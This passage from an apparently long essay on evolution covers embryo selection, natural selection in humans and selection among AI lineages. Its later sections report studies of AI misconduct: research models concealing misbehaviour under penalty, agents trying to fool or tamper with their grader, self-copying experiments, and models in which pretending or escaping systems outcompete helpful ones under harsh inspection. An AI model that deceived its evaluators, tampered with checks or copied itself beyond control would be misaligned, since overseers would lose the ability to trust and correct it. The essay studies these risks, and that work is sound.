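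In *Enhancement and obsolescence* (2015), Robert Sparrow describes a similar problem that would arise even without AI. He compares enhancement to buying a phone that is out of date almost as soon as its owner has learned to use it, because people with early enhancements would soon have to compete with people who had better ones. The comparison applies most strongly to genetic enhancements, which parents choose once. An implant can improve through software, as Arbaugh's did when Neuralink rewrote the program that interprets his brain signals and more than restored the speed he had lost. But people can also get better software on a laptop, without surgery.

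Prospective parents already allow for technical progress. Metacelsus (2026), in *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, describes choosing among their own embryos and argues that heart disease should count for less than it does in current health scores. A boy born in 2027 probably wouldn't develop it until middle age, when treatment is likely to be much better. By the same reasoning, extra IQ points would be worth less in the job market of 2049, though parents might still want them for other reasons.

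More powerful genetic methods wouldn't remove the delay, because the resulting children would still need about twenty years to reach the job market. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). They thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could greatly increase the effect by allowing several rounds of selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, a Herasight representative said that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away".

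### What people might give up

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that if competition continued long after people became able to redesign their own minds, it could favour very capable beings that lack the experiences people value. His scenarios mostly concern uploads, which are simulations of human minds that run on computers and can copy and edit themselves.

In one scenario, uploads gradually replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better. An upload might start by buying a module for arithmetic, then others for memory and planning. Each purchase makes it more productive, but the system that remains at the end may not be conscious, and customers would pay for its work whether or not it was.

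In the other scenario the workers are still conscious, but they do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that humour, music, play and art may have helped our ancestors partly because they showed ability to mates and allies in ways that were hard to fake. If uploads could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, those that still spent time on such displays would be at a disadvantage. An upload that no longer enjoyed music wouldn't see losing it as a drawback of augmenting itself.

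Such a worker might enjoy its work. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against judging this by imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our loved ones again. He thinks people's average experience during working hours is a somewhat better guide.

Whether valued activities would disappear depends on how strong selection is and how long it lasts. If uploads that make time for music grow 5% less in each round of copying, their numbers relative to other uploads will fall by more than 99% after 100 rounds. Yet there could still be more of them than at the start, and those that owned property might live well without outcompeting anyone. Some abilities may also require consciousness, in which case competition would preserve it.

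Bostrom presented these scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts. They depend on rapid copying, which none of today's augmentations allow. Children don't inherit their parents' implants, and the genes of a selected embryo spread only as fast as people have children.

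## What could change over generations

Economic success can change a population's genes only by affecting how many children people have, how many of those children survive, or how early in life people have them. For example, if people with genes that help them work well with AI earned ten times as much as everyone else but had the same number of children, those genes would be no more common in the next generation.

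### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a short formula to predict how fast a trait will change:

R = h²S

R is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is how far the parents' average is above the population's, counting each parent once per child. S corresponds to the selection term in the Price equation. Heritability, h², is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. S alone would overstate the change, because children don't inherit their parents' training or luck.

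Suppose skill with AI has a heritability of 0.4, and people one standard deviation more skilled than average have 5% more children (2.1 instead of 2, for example). The selection differential, S, is then 0.05 standard deviations, and the change per generation, R, is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations. If selection stayed constant, a change of one standard deviation would take 50 generations, or about 1,400 years at 28 years each. If S were five times as large, the change would still take 280 years.

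### Schooling and family size

Researchers can look for selection in living populations by checking whether people with higher polygenic scores for a trait have more children. People with higher scores for schooling generally have fewer children.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, combined genetic data on 109,120 Icelanders with family records. For each standard deviation increase in the genetic score for schooling, women had 0.084 fewer children and men had 0.054 fewer. Women had 2.84 children on average, and a mother supplies half of each child's genes, so the differences in how many children women had change the next generation's average score by (−0.084 / 2) / 2.84, or −0.015 standard deviations, and the differences among men add about −0.010.

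People with high scores also have their children later, which slows the spread of their genes. Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take 1,000 years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and a score that captured all of it could be falling two or three times as fast.

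Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, found a similar pattern in about 350,000 British people. Genetic scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. They explain this with an economic theory of family size. Suppose each child takes up a fraction b of a parent's working time. A parent with N children and a full-time wage of W has an income of Y = (1 − bN)W. The parent's satisfaction is u(Y) + aN, where a is how much they value each child, and u rises with income but by less and less. When the wage goes up, the value of having another child changes by:

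−b u′(Y) − bY u″(Y)

The first term is negative because time away from work now means losing more income. The second is positive because a richer parent misses the lost income less (u″ is negative). If every doubling of income adds the same amount to satisfaction, the two terms cancel out. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui argue that the first effect dominates for poorer people and single parents, and that the two are closer to balance for the better off. In their data, the genetic scores were indeed more strongly linked to family size among people with low incomes and people without a partner.

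Early births account for much of the pattern. Among British mothers who had their first child at 22 or later, selection went in the opposite direction. In Iceland, the link between the score and the number of children disappeared when the researchers excluded children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger. Very young parenthood has since become much rarer in both countries, so selection may be different today.

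The American evidence supports only part of the economic theory. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, studied 8,827 white Americans and found that people with higher genetic scores for education tended to have fewer children in all three generations. This link was stronger among poorer and unmarried people, as the theory predicts, but not among less educated people. They estimate, in what they call a guess, that selection lowers average IQ by about 0.6 points a generation. Actual IQ scores and years of schooling both rose in the late twentieth century, so environmental changes must have outweighed any genetic decline.

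Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans* (2016) uses a study by the economist Jonathan Beauchamp to compare the effect of selection on schooling with the actual change. Selection was reducing schooling by between one and six weeks a generation, but actual schooling rose by 6.2 years over 75 years, or about three generations.

It's less clear which traits are under selection. A genetic score for schooling partly reflects family background, as do the IQ scores used to select embryos. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* found that the score's link with children's achievement at 16 fell by a third after adjusting for their parents' scores. Schooling itself can also relate to family size differently than the genetic score does. Icelandic men with more education had slightly more children than other men with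 the same score. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions for men and women. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) adds that few studies cover non-white populations.

If AI raises the pay of people with traits that complement it, these results give no reason to expect those traits to become genetically more common. Higher pay could make them rarer, because parents would give up more income for time with their children. But every term in the formula contains b, so if AI lowered b by taking over much of the work of raising children, wages would have less effect on family size in either direction.

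### Thrift before the industrial revolution

Before modern medicine, wealth could affect how many children survived. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav built a model of this in 2002. In the model, some families prefer to have many children, while others prefer to have fewer and invest more in each. When the economy is poor, children who received more investment earn more and can support more surviving children of their own, so families that invest more become more common. Their growing share speeds up technical progress, which makes education more valuable. Once most families are no longer poor, those that prefer many children gain the advantage. The model works whether parents pass on their preference through genes or upbringing.

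In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark argued that something similar had happened in England. Wills from around 1600 suggested that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There weren't enough well-off positions for all those children, so many moved down in society. Clark thought they took habits such as patience and hard work with them, which then spread through culture and perhaps genes.

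The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how large the genetic effect could have been. Suppose the richer half of the population had twice as many surviving children as the poorer half, and that patience had a correlation of 0.2 with wealth. S would be about 0.05. With a heritability of 0.4, patience would have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations over the 20 generations from 1250 to 1800, enough to put about two thirds of people above the old average. But the example favours Clark's argument, because it applies the gap between the richest and poorest to everyone. A correlation of 0.1 would also halve the result.

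Critics disputed the argument's claim about inheritance. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argued that children of exceptional parents tend to be closer to average than their parents, so a family's advantage fades within a few generations. The economist Samuel Bowles pointed out that children resemble their parents only weakly in the relevant personality traits. Rich parents also left their children money, land and connections, whose effects can look like inherited talent.

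Ancient DNA provides a partial test. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the DNA of 15,836 people from Europe and neighbouring parts of the Near East. Over ten thousand years, a genetic score that today predicts household income rose by 1.12 standard deviations, and a similar score for schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. This counts against strong selection for such traits in the centuries Clark studied, though a study of the whole region could miss a trend confined to England.

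The researchers also warn against taking these scores literally, since societies without writing had no schooling to select for. The genetic variants overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so the advantage may have had more to do with diet than with thinking.

### Brooks's predictions

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks asked in a 2024 article how everyday use of AI might affect human evolution. Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways* lists his predictions, and Brooks explains several of them himself in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. They vary in how speculative they are:

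| Prediction | How it might happen | Evidence | How speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in mating and social behaviour | AI companions and dating apps affect who forms couples | A direct route to having children, but the role of genes is a guess | Moderately |
| Changes in personality and mood disorders | AI changes which temperaments do well socially | Genetic scores for depression already predict family size, but AI's effect is a guess | Considerably |
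| Changes in attention | People who resist addictive feeds have more time for sleep and relationships | In British and American data, a higher genetic score for ADHD went with more children | Highly |
| Smaller brains | AI takes over memory, and smaller heads make birth safer | Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on brain volume | Extremely |

Brooks's prediction that human brains will shrink further extends a trend that may not exist. He assumes that brains have shrunk over recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge reduced the need to remember things. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a decline to about 3,000 years ago, but Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data a year later and found none. Even if brains did shrink, they would continue to do so only if people with smaller brains now had more surviving children, and caesarean sections have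 made a large head less dangerous at birth.

Brooks compares people's possible future with the domestication of dogs. When wolves began to live near humans, people chased away or killed the more nervous and aggressive ones, so the calmer ones left more descendants, without anyone having to intend it. But domestication is fast only when tameness strongly affects which animals breed. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev let roughly the tamest tenth of his foxes breed each year. This gave a selection differential of about 1.75 standard deviations, 35 times the one in the AI example. Foxes can also breed at a year old, so their generations are much shorter than ours. AI might make people more docile, but there is no sign that it stops less docile people from having children.

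Brooks himself expects the genetic effects to be small compared with AI's immediate effects on people's lives and on culture.

### Whether people and AI could become one individual

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 that people and AI could come to form a single evolutionary individual. Such an individual reproduces as a whole, so selection would act on the combination of people and AI.

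The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes. One became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live alone. When the cell divides, its offspring inherit both partners. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of something similar in AI's influence on people's partners and careers and people's growing dependence on it, according to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025). In their scenario, people would handle reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

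But dependence alone doesn't make humans and AI a single evolutionary individual. People have long depended on cooking and clothes without forming one with either. Lewontin's three conditions must also hold for human-AI pairs: the pairs must differ, the differences must affect how many new pairs they produce, and the new pairs must resemble the ones that produced them. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes three routes and asks whether each meets these conditions.

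On the first route, AI systems don't reproduce but persist and improve through retraining, as large language models do now, and they change which people do well. This can affect human evolution, but it doesn't create a new individual, because the person and the AI system don't reproduce as a unit. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only when paired with a particular AI system.

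The second route requires AI systems that copy themselves with variation and form their own evolving lineages. People would then have to become reliably tied to these lineages, as animals are to their gut microbes. The interests of the two sides would also have to align. Otherwise, selection would favour AI lineages that spread faster by abandoning or exploiting their human partners. Biological partnerships often depend on punishing or avoiding partners that cheat.

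On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that this would only require copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. Suppose every newborn receives an assistant built from her mother's and father's assistants, including what those assistants have learned about the family. If families with one kind of assistant had more children, both that kind of assistant and the genes of the people using it would spread. A law or strong custom that lasted for many generations would be enough, without anyone adding anything to human DNA.

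Rainey considers this the clearest candidate, but people now replace their AI systems every few months, often with the same few products. If a child replaces her parents' assistant with the latest model, her pairing with AI will resemble her classmates' more than her parents'. Personal records and preferences might survive such upgrades, but they would also have to affect how many children people have, and keep doing so as the technology changed.

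Companies could make the change sooner, because they wouldn't have to wait for anyone to have children. They already compete, but they rarely produce new companies that resemble them, partly because so much of their knowledge is tacit. Rainey suggests that AI could store a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a form that others can copy. The copy could then recruit people and start a similar company elsewhere. Competition would favour the business-AI combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and these would probably hire and keep people who followed the AI's routines.

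People might not be in charge of such a combination. The mitochondrion's ancestor lost most of its genes, and the other partner gave rise to the nucleus that controls the cell. Rainey points out that people could end up in a role like the mitochondrion's even though they created AI. Becoming inseparable from AI would also not show that people had gained from it. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* notes that partners in nature can become unable to live apart even when there is no evidence that either is better off than before.

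Hochberg thinks such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier ones produced more complex and stable forms of life. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. These are theories about what would count as a transition, and there is no evidence that one has begun. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Rainey's first paper, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than others in the field.

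### Customs spread faster than genes

People can pass on a habit in an afternoon, to friends, colleagues and pupils as well as their children. A 2026 experiment by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people would keep passing on something they had learned from AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) reports that 1,155 people played a game in which the best strategy was to accept small early losses for larger gains later. They played in successive "generations", and each generation could watch successful players from the one before.

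Only one of the 600 people in the groups without AI found the strategy independently. Another 15 groups started with some AI players that had already learned it, and people in nine of those groups were still using it at the end. An earlier version of the paper, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), reports that 30% to 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed groups mentioned the strategy when they described how they had played.

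The strategy lasted because people could learn it and see that it scored better, and most chose to copy the best player. A visible score makes it unusually easy to tell whom to copy. It is much harder to tell whether a family that uses AI to settle arguments gets on better than one that doesn't, so a bad custom could spread as easily as a good one.

Growing up with AI could change a population even if adults never changed. Suppose every child born from now on learns to ask an AI before asking a person, and nobody alive today picks up the habit. If people live to 80 and the number of births is steady, half the population will have the habit after 40 years. Some skills could disappear in the same way. Immigrant families often lose their original language within three generations, because parents who barely speak it can't teach it to their children. Parents who have never written a difficult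 letter without AI would have the same trouble teaching their children to write one.

Groups can spread their customs by attracting members, being copied or raising more children. An AI-using community that became visibly rich would probably attract imitators within a few years. But the Amish, who restrict modern technology, have grown from about 5,000 people in North America in 1900 to about 400,000 today because they have large families and most of their children stay. If AI-using groups have few children, they could become a smaller share of the population while earning most of its income, even if none of those children leave for other groups.

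Customs, skills, family sizes and the mix of communities can all change a great deal in 50 years, but genes can't, except in the few children whose parents select embryos. Two generations at the rate in the breeder's equation example would move the average by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to detect without a very large study. Rainey's third route would barely have started by then, because a child born in 2027 who inherited her parents' assistant probably wouldn't have a child to pass it on to until she was about 30.

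## Which AI systems spread, and whether they benefit people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts a human generation at 25 to 30 years, and says developers can train, deploy and replace an AI system within three months to a year. At those rates, between 25 and 120 generations of AI pass in one human generation. Selection among AI lineages, families of systems descended from one another by copying, retraining or imitation, could therefore have large effects within a single human lifetime.

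People have reason to copy AI systems that serve them well. But a system could also spread because it is good at getting itself copied, whether or not anyone benefits. Researchers disagree about which kind competition will favour.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that competition would tend to favour deceptive and power-seeking AI agents. AI systems differ, some leave more copies than others, and new versions resemble old ones, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In nature, selection mostly produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as when animals help relatives or trade favours, and Hendrycks doubted that these would apply to AI systems far more capable than people. He expected companies and governments to adopt whichever agents best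 helped them beat their rivals, and to hand those agents more and more decisions.

"Selfish" can describe behaviour as well as motives. A virus has no desires, yet it spreads at its host's expense, and software could do the same.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article in *PNAS* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that the danger depends on who controls the copying. Under "breeder" conditions, people decide which systems to copy and which traits to favour. Under "ecosystem" conditions, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and any trait that helps them do so spreads. A company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the most helpful one is a breeder. An ecosystem would form if programs could move between servers by themselves and those that seized the most computing time left the most copies.

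Small ecosystems of this kind already exist in laboratories. In Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, simple programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs, and others then evolved to exploit the parasites. None of these programs was intelligent. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and his co-authors give the biological example of rabies, a very simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of mammals. They therefore think self-copying AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

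### The comparison with dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in their 2025 paper *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people do. For example, GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild.

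Competition between breeders need not change this. Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

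Müller and his co-authors think the comparison between AI and domesticated species is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that don't help either escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which lets people control other species. Boudry replies in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. That is true, but chess programs can only choose chess moves, so they are weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

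They also disagree about what happens when many people can copy and modify a system, such as when a developer publishes its weights. Müller and his co-authors think this is more like an ecosystem than a farm, because a platform may favour systems that hold users' attention and a criminal may favour ones that evade filters. Boudry replies that these people are still breeders, even if there are thousands of them acting separately. He argues that if someone designs an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from human greed, as it does with cigarettes.

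In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeding can go wrong even when people stay in charge. Breeders can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, and tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to copy themselves. They agreed that this hasn't yet become evolution, but wanted regulation before it does, because the worst outcome they considered possible was the collapse of society.

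Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably "go feral" eventually, reproducing without human control, and that attempts to destroy them would favour the ones that are hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never led to catastrophe.

The argument is hard to settle partly because nobody has defined when breeding ends. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest examining five properties of an AI system:

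- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories or tools persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it can vary them;
- whether anything, such as sales or evasion of controls, selects among the variants;
- whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers.

A system that merely copies itself has only some of these properties.

Most AI systems still spread because people choose them, so Boudry and Friederich describe the present better than Hendrycks does. But the cigarette comparison also shows that people can choose things that harm them. People bred tobacco, and it has killed millions of them. Whether domesticated AI benefits people depends on which traits people select for and what else changes as a result.

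### An experiment with twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

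Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random. The model then rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent.

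The agents never learned the payment rules. They had no memory and got no feedback, so none of them could plan to make money. Even so, the two markets produced very different populations. These are the averages over ten runs of each:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
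| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that fined mistakes, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and prompts came to include instructions like "Double-check your calculations". In the market that charged for tokens, a typical first-round agent lost about 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts in that market came to include "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

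The neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Any trend would then come from the rewriting, which is the transmission effect in the Price equation. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.117), but some of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes may also have come from rewriting rather than selection. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. In the market that charged for tokens, selection lowered accuracy even though rewriting seemed, if anything, to raise it.

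Accuracy fell, even though nobody in that market was paying for wrong answers, because it was correlated with token use (r = 0.82 across 1,751 agents). The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning, so an agent's main way to work through a problem was to write out the steps, and each step cost money. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for characteristics like these, where selection that changes one also changes the other.

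The market was artificial, since few customers would keep paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. A model with a calculator tool might have been both brief and accurate, which would have removed the correlation between brevity and inaccuracy. The danger is greater where customers can't check the answer, as with much legal or medical advice. Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, so they have reason to prefer brief agents and could lose quality without noticing.

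Pilgrim and colleagues say the agents that survived resemble Hendrycks's selfish AI, though none was pursuing its own interest. The agents also fit Boudry's description of domestication, because people set the rules and controlled all the copying. Harmful traits can evidently spread even under this kind of control if people measure the wrong thing.

### When helping people pays

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ask when selection favours AI that helps people even though helping slows its own growth. In their model, a self-directed copy of an AI system spends everything it earns on making more copies, while a helpful copy spends part of its earnings on a service to people, such as public-health work.

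Suppose that in a normal generation a self-directed copy leaves two successors and a helpful copy leaves one. But in one generation in ten, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, perhaps because all the copies share a flaw or a data centre. People then restore only the helpful copies, so each helpful copy still leaves one successor and the self-directed copies leave none.

A self-directed copy leaves 1.8 successors on average, against 1 for a helpful copy. Yet a lineage made up entirely of self-directed copies disappears at the first failure. If a share f of the lineage's activity is helpful, its size is multiplied by 2 − f in a normal generation and by f in a failure. Since these multiplications compound, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

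0.9 ln(2 − f) + 0.1 ln f

This is greatest when f is 0.2. The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies over nine normal generations and one failure:

| Share of activity that is helpful | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 20,400 |
| 20% | 39,700 |
| 50% | 19,200 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Here, helping people slows an AI lineage's growth in normal times but saves part of the lineage when something goes wrong. Selection can favour this behaviour even if no AI system cares about people or understands why its lineage survives.

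The insurance only works if people restore the right copies. Lo and Zhao derive the best helpful share for the general case:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r

Here p is the chance of a failure, and c is the fraction of normal growth that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and r is 2s − 1. Restoration by people adds h successors, and a is the number of successors that a copy leaves through its own recovery. If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero.

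In the example, p/c is 0.1/0.5, or 20%, and the other two terms are zero. If people are right 95% of the time, the best share falls to 15%, because some self-directed copies get the insurance without paying for it. Below about 85% accuracy, the best share is zero.

General gratitude doesn't affect which lineages spread. If helpful AI makes people richer and they run more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain as much as helpful ones, without giving up successors to help. The reward has to go to the copies that helped. If people also reward those copies in normal times with enough extra successors to replace those given up by helping (one each, in the example), selection favours a lineage that is 100% helpful. Much of the AI business may already work this way, since customers pay for systems they find useful. The insurance matters most for help that customers don't pay for.

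The result also depends on copies of the same system behaving differently. If they all did the same thing in any given generation, mixing would offer no protection, and the best lineage would be entirely helpful or entirely self-directed. In the example, the entirely self-directed lineage would win if it could save just over one copy in 512 by itself, because nine normal generations multiply it by 512. Real copies often behave alike because they share their weights, though they also work for different users on different tasks.

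Nobody has measured how often whole lineages fail or how much they lose by helping, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theory rather than forecasts. Companies also decide most of what selection determines in the model. A developer may retire a healthy lineage because it has built a better one, or rescue a failing one because it has already spent so much on it.

### AI that can recover by itself

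Helping people is less useful to AI copies that can recover from failures on their own. Suppose self-directed copies leave an average of 0.1 successors in a failure because some of them have backups, while helpful copies still leave one. The best share of helpful copies then falls from 20% to 10%. It falls to zero once self-directed copies leave more than about 0.18 successors. In Lo and Zhao's own version, self-recovery benefits both kinds of copy equally, and the limit is about 0.22. In both versions, helping people stops being an advantage long before AI can recover as well alone as it does with human help.

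The change is more abrupt if a lineage has to use its own resources for backups. In the example, the best lineage devotes 20% of its activity to helping people. That activity yields half the normal growth, so the lineage gives up 10% of its normal growth overall. If the same resources would provide more recovery when used for backups, the best lineage still gives up 10%, but puts all of it into backups. A small improvement in backup technology can therefore take the helpful share straight from 20% to zero.

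Growth alone can have the same effect. If engineers can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's chance of being restored falls as the AI population grows, so copies gain less by helping people in exchange for repairs. A lineage that can keep growing without people will eventually stop helping them. This wouldn't apply to a repair such as a software patch, which can fix a million copies as easily as one.

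### Who does the checking

Someone also has to find out which AI systems deserve support. Suppose a town's clinics use several AI systems, and a few residents spend their evenings checking which ones give honest advice. If their work leads to better systems, every patient benefits, including those who did no checking. Each resident would do slightly better by leaving the checking to others, but nobody will check if they all do that.

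Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people. Some check accurately whether AI systems are helpful but give something up to do so, and the others support AI systems at random. When everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who check always do worse than those who don't, so checking dies out. Selection then stops favouring helpful AI, even if the AI still depends completely on people.

Checking can survive if checkers keep some of the benefit, but only once enough people take part. In the example with failures, people had to judge correctly about 85% of the time on average before selection favoured any help from the AI. If checkers are always right and everyone else is right half the time, at least 69% of people must check to reach that level. Below it, one more checker doesn't change the AI and gains nothing from checking.

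In the model, checking is an inherited trait, and people who check leave fewer descendants. If checking is instead a habit, it could disappear much sooner, because people can see that neighbours who skip it get the same AI. But people can also pay a testing laboratory to check once for everyone, so that each person pays very little. The model leaves out such institutions, which Lo and Zhao acknowledge could change the result.

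### Whether some help is enough

Selection can favour AI systems that help people somewhat and still leave people worse off. In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, self-directed activity makes it shrink, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, and AI's influence has no upper limit, more than half of all AI activity must be helpful for people to survive in the long run. A lineage that grows fastest when 20% of its activity is helpful would fall well short of that.

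In this model, AI that depends entirely on people can't wipe them out. As the human population declines, people restore fewer copies of the AI, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply until the human population recovers. AI that can grow by itself isn't limited in this way.

In between, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at random times. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one run, AI failed five times in the first human generation and people thrived, while in another it failed only once and people died out. The extra failures in the first run held AI back while the human population grew and people's support became more valuable.

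These results depend on a link between AI activity and population size that Lo and Zhao assumed rather than derived from how people earn a living or what they consume. The simulations therefore can't estimate the odds of human survival.

### Penalties and imitation

People can also act directly, by refusing to copy systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao work through a case in which helping costs a system 10% of its growth, pretending to help costs 15%, and escaping human control costs 20%. Inspectors misjudge one honest system in ten, whether it is helpful or openly self-directed, but pretenders always fool them. The penalty is a cut in the number of copies a system may leave:

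| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pretending |

The numbers show growth relative to a self-directed system that faces no penalty. Penalties between about 12% and 56% favour helpful systems. Harsher ones favour pretenders, because helpful systems sometimes get punished by mistake and pretenders never do. In this example, if inspectors made half as many mistakes, even a 100% penalty would favour helpful systems.

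Some AI systems have hidden misbehaviour or interfered with their evaluators. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which reasoning models that were strongly penalised for visible misbehaviour learned to conceal it. They also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Neither case involved lineages competing over many generations, but both suggest that AI systems can already pretend to behave well.

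If people stop enforcing the penalties, how quickly helpfulness declines depends on which copies they continue to support. Suppose helping reduces growth by 5% and people restore copies at random. Over 50 AI generations, or one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful copies to self-directed ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value. The decline is much slower if people still tend to restore the helpful copies. In three simulations of this second case, helpful activity averaged at least 87% of all AI activity during the first human generation after the penalties ended, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20% and 48%. People who saw only those first decades might reasonably conclude that the penalties were unnecessary.

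## Whether resources shift from people to machines

Every copy of an AI system runs on chips and electricity that people could use for something else. If the AI lineages that put the most resources into making more AI are the ones that spread, less may be left for people. Prices ought to prevent this, because people pay for food and haircuts and have no use for a machine that only makes more machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether prices would be enough.

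### An economy in which machines make machines

The model economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and consumption goods, which stand for everything people want. Firms use hardware and electricity to produce output, and each unit of output can become either one new machine or one unit of consumption goods. Machines wear out after one round of production, so some output must go to replacing them. The electricity supply is fixed, and people own all of it and all the firms.

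As an illustration, suppose there are 100 units of electricity and that H machines produce 400H / (100 + H) units of output.

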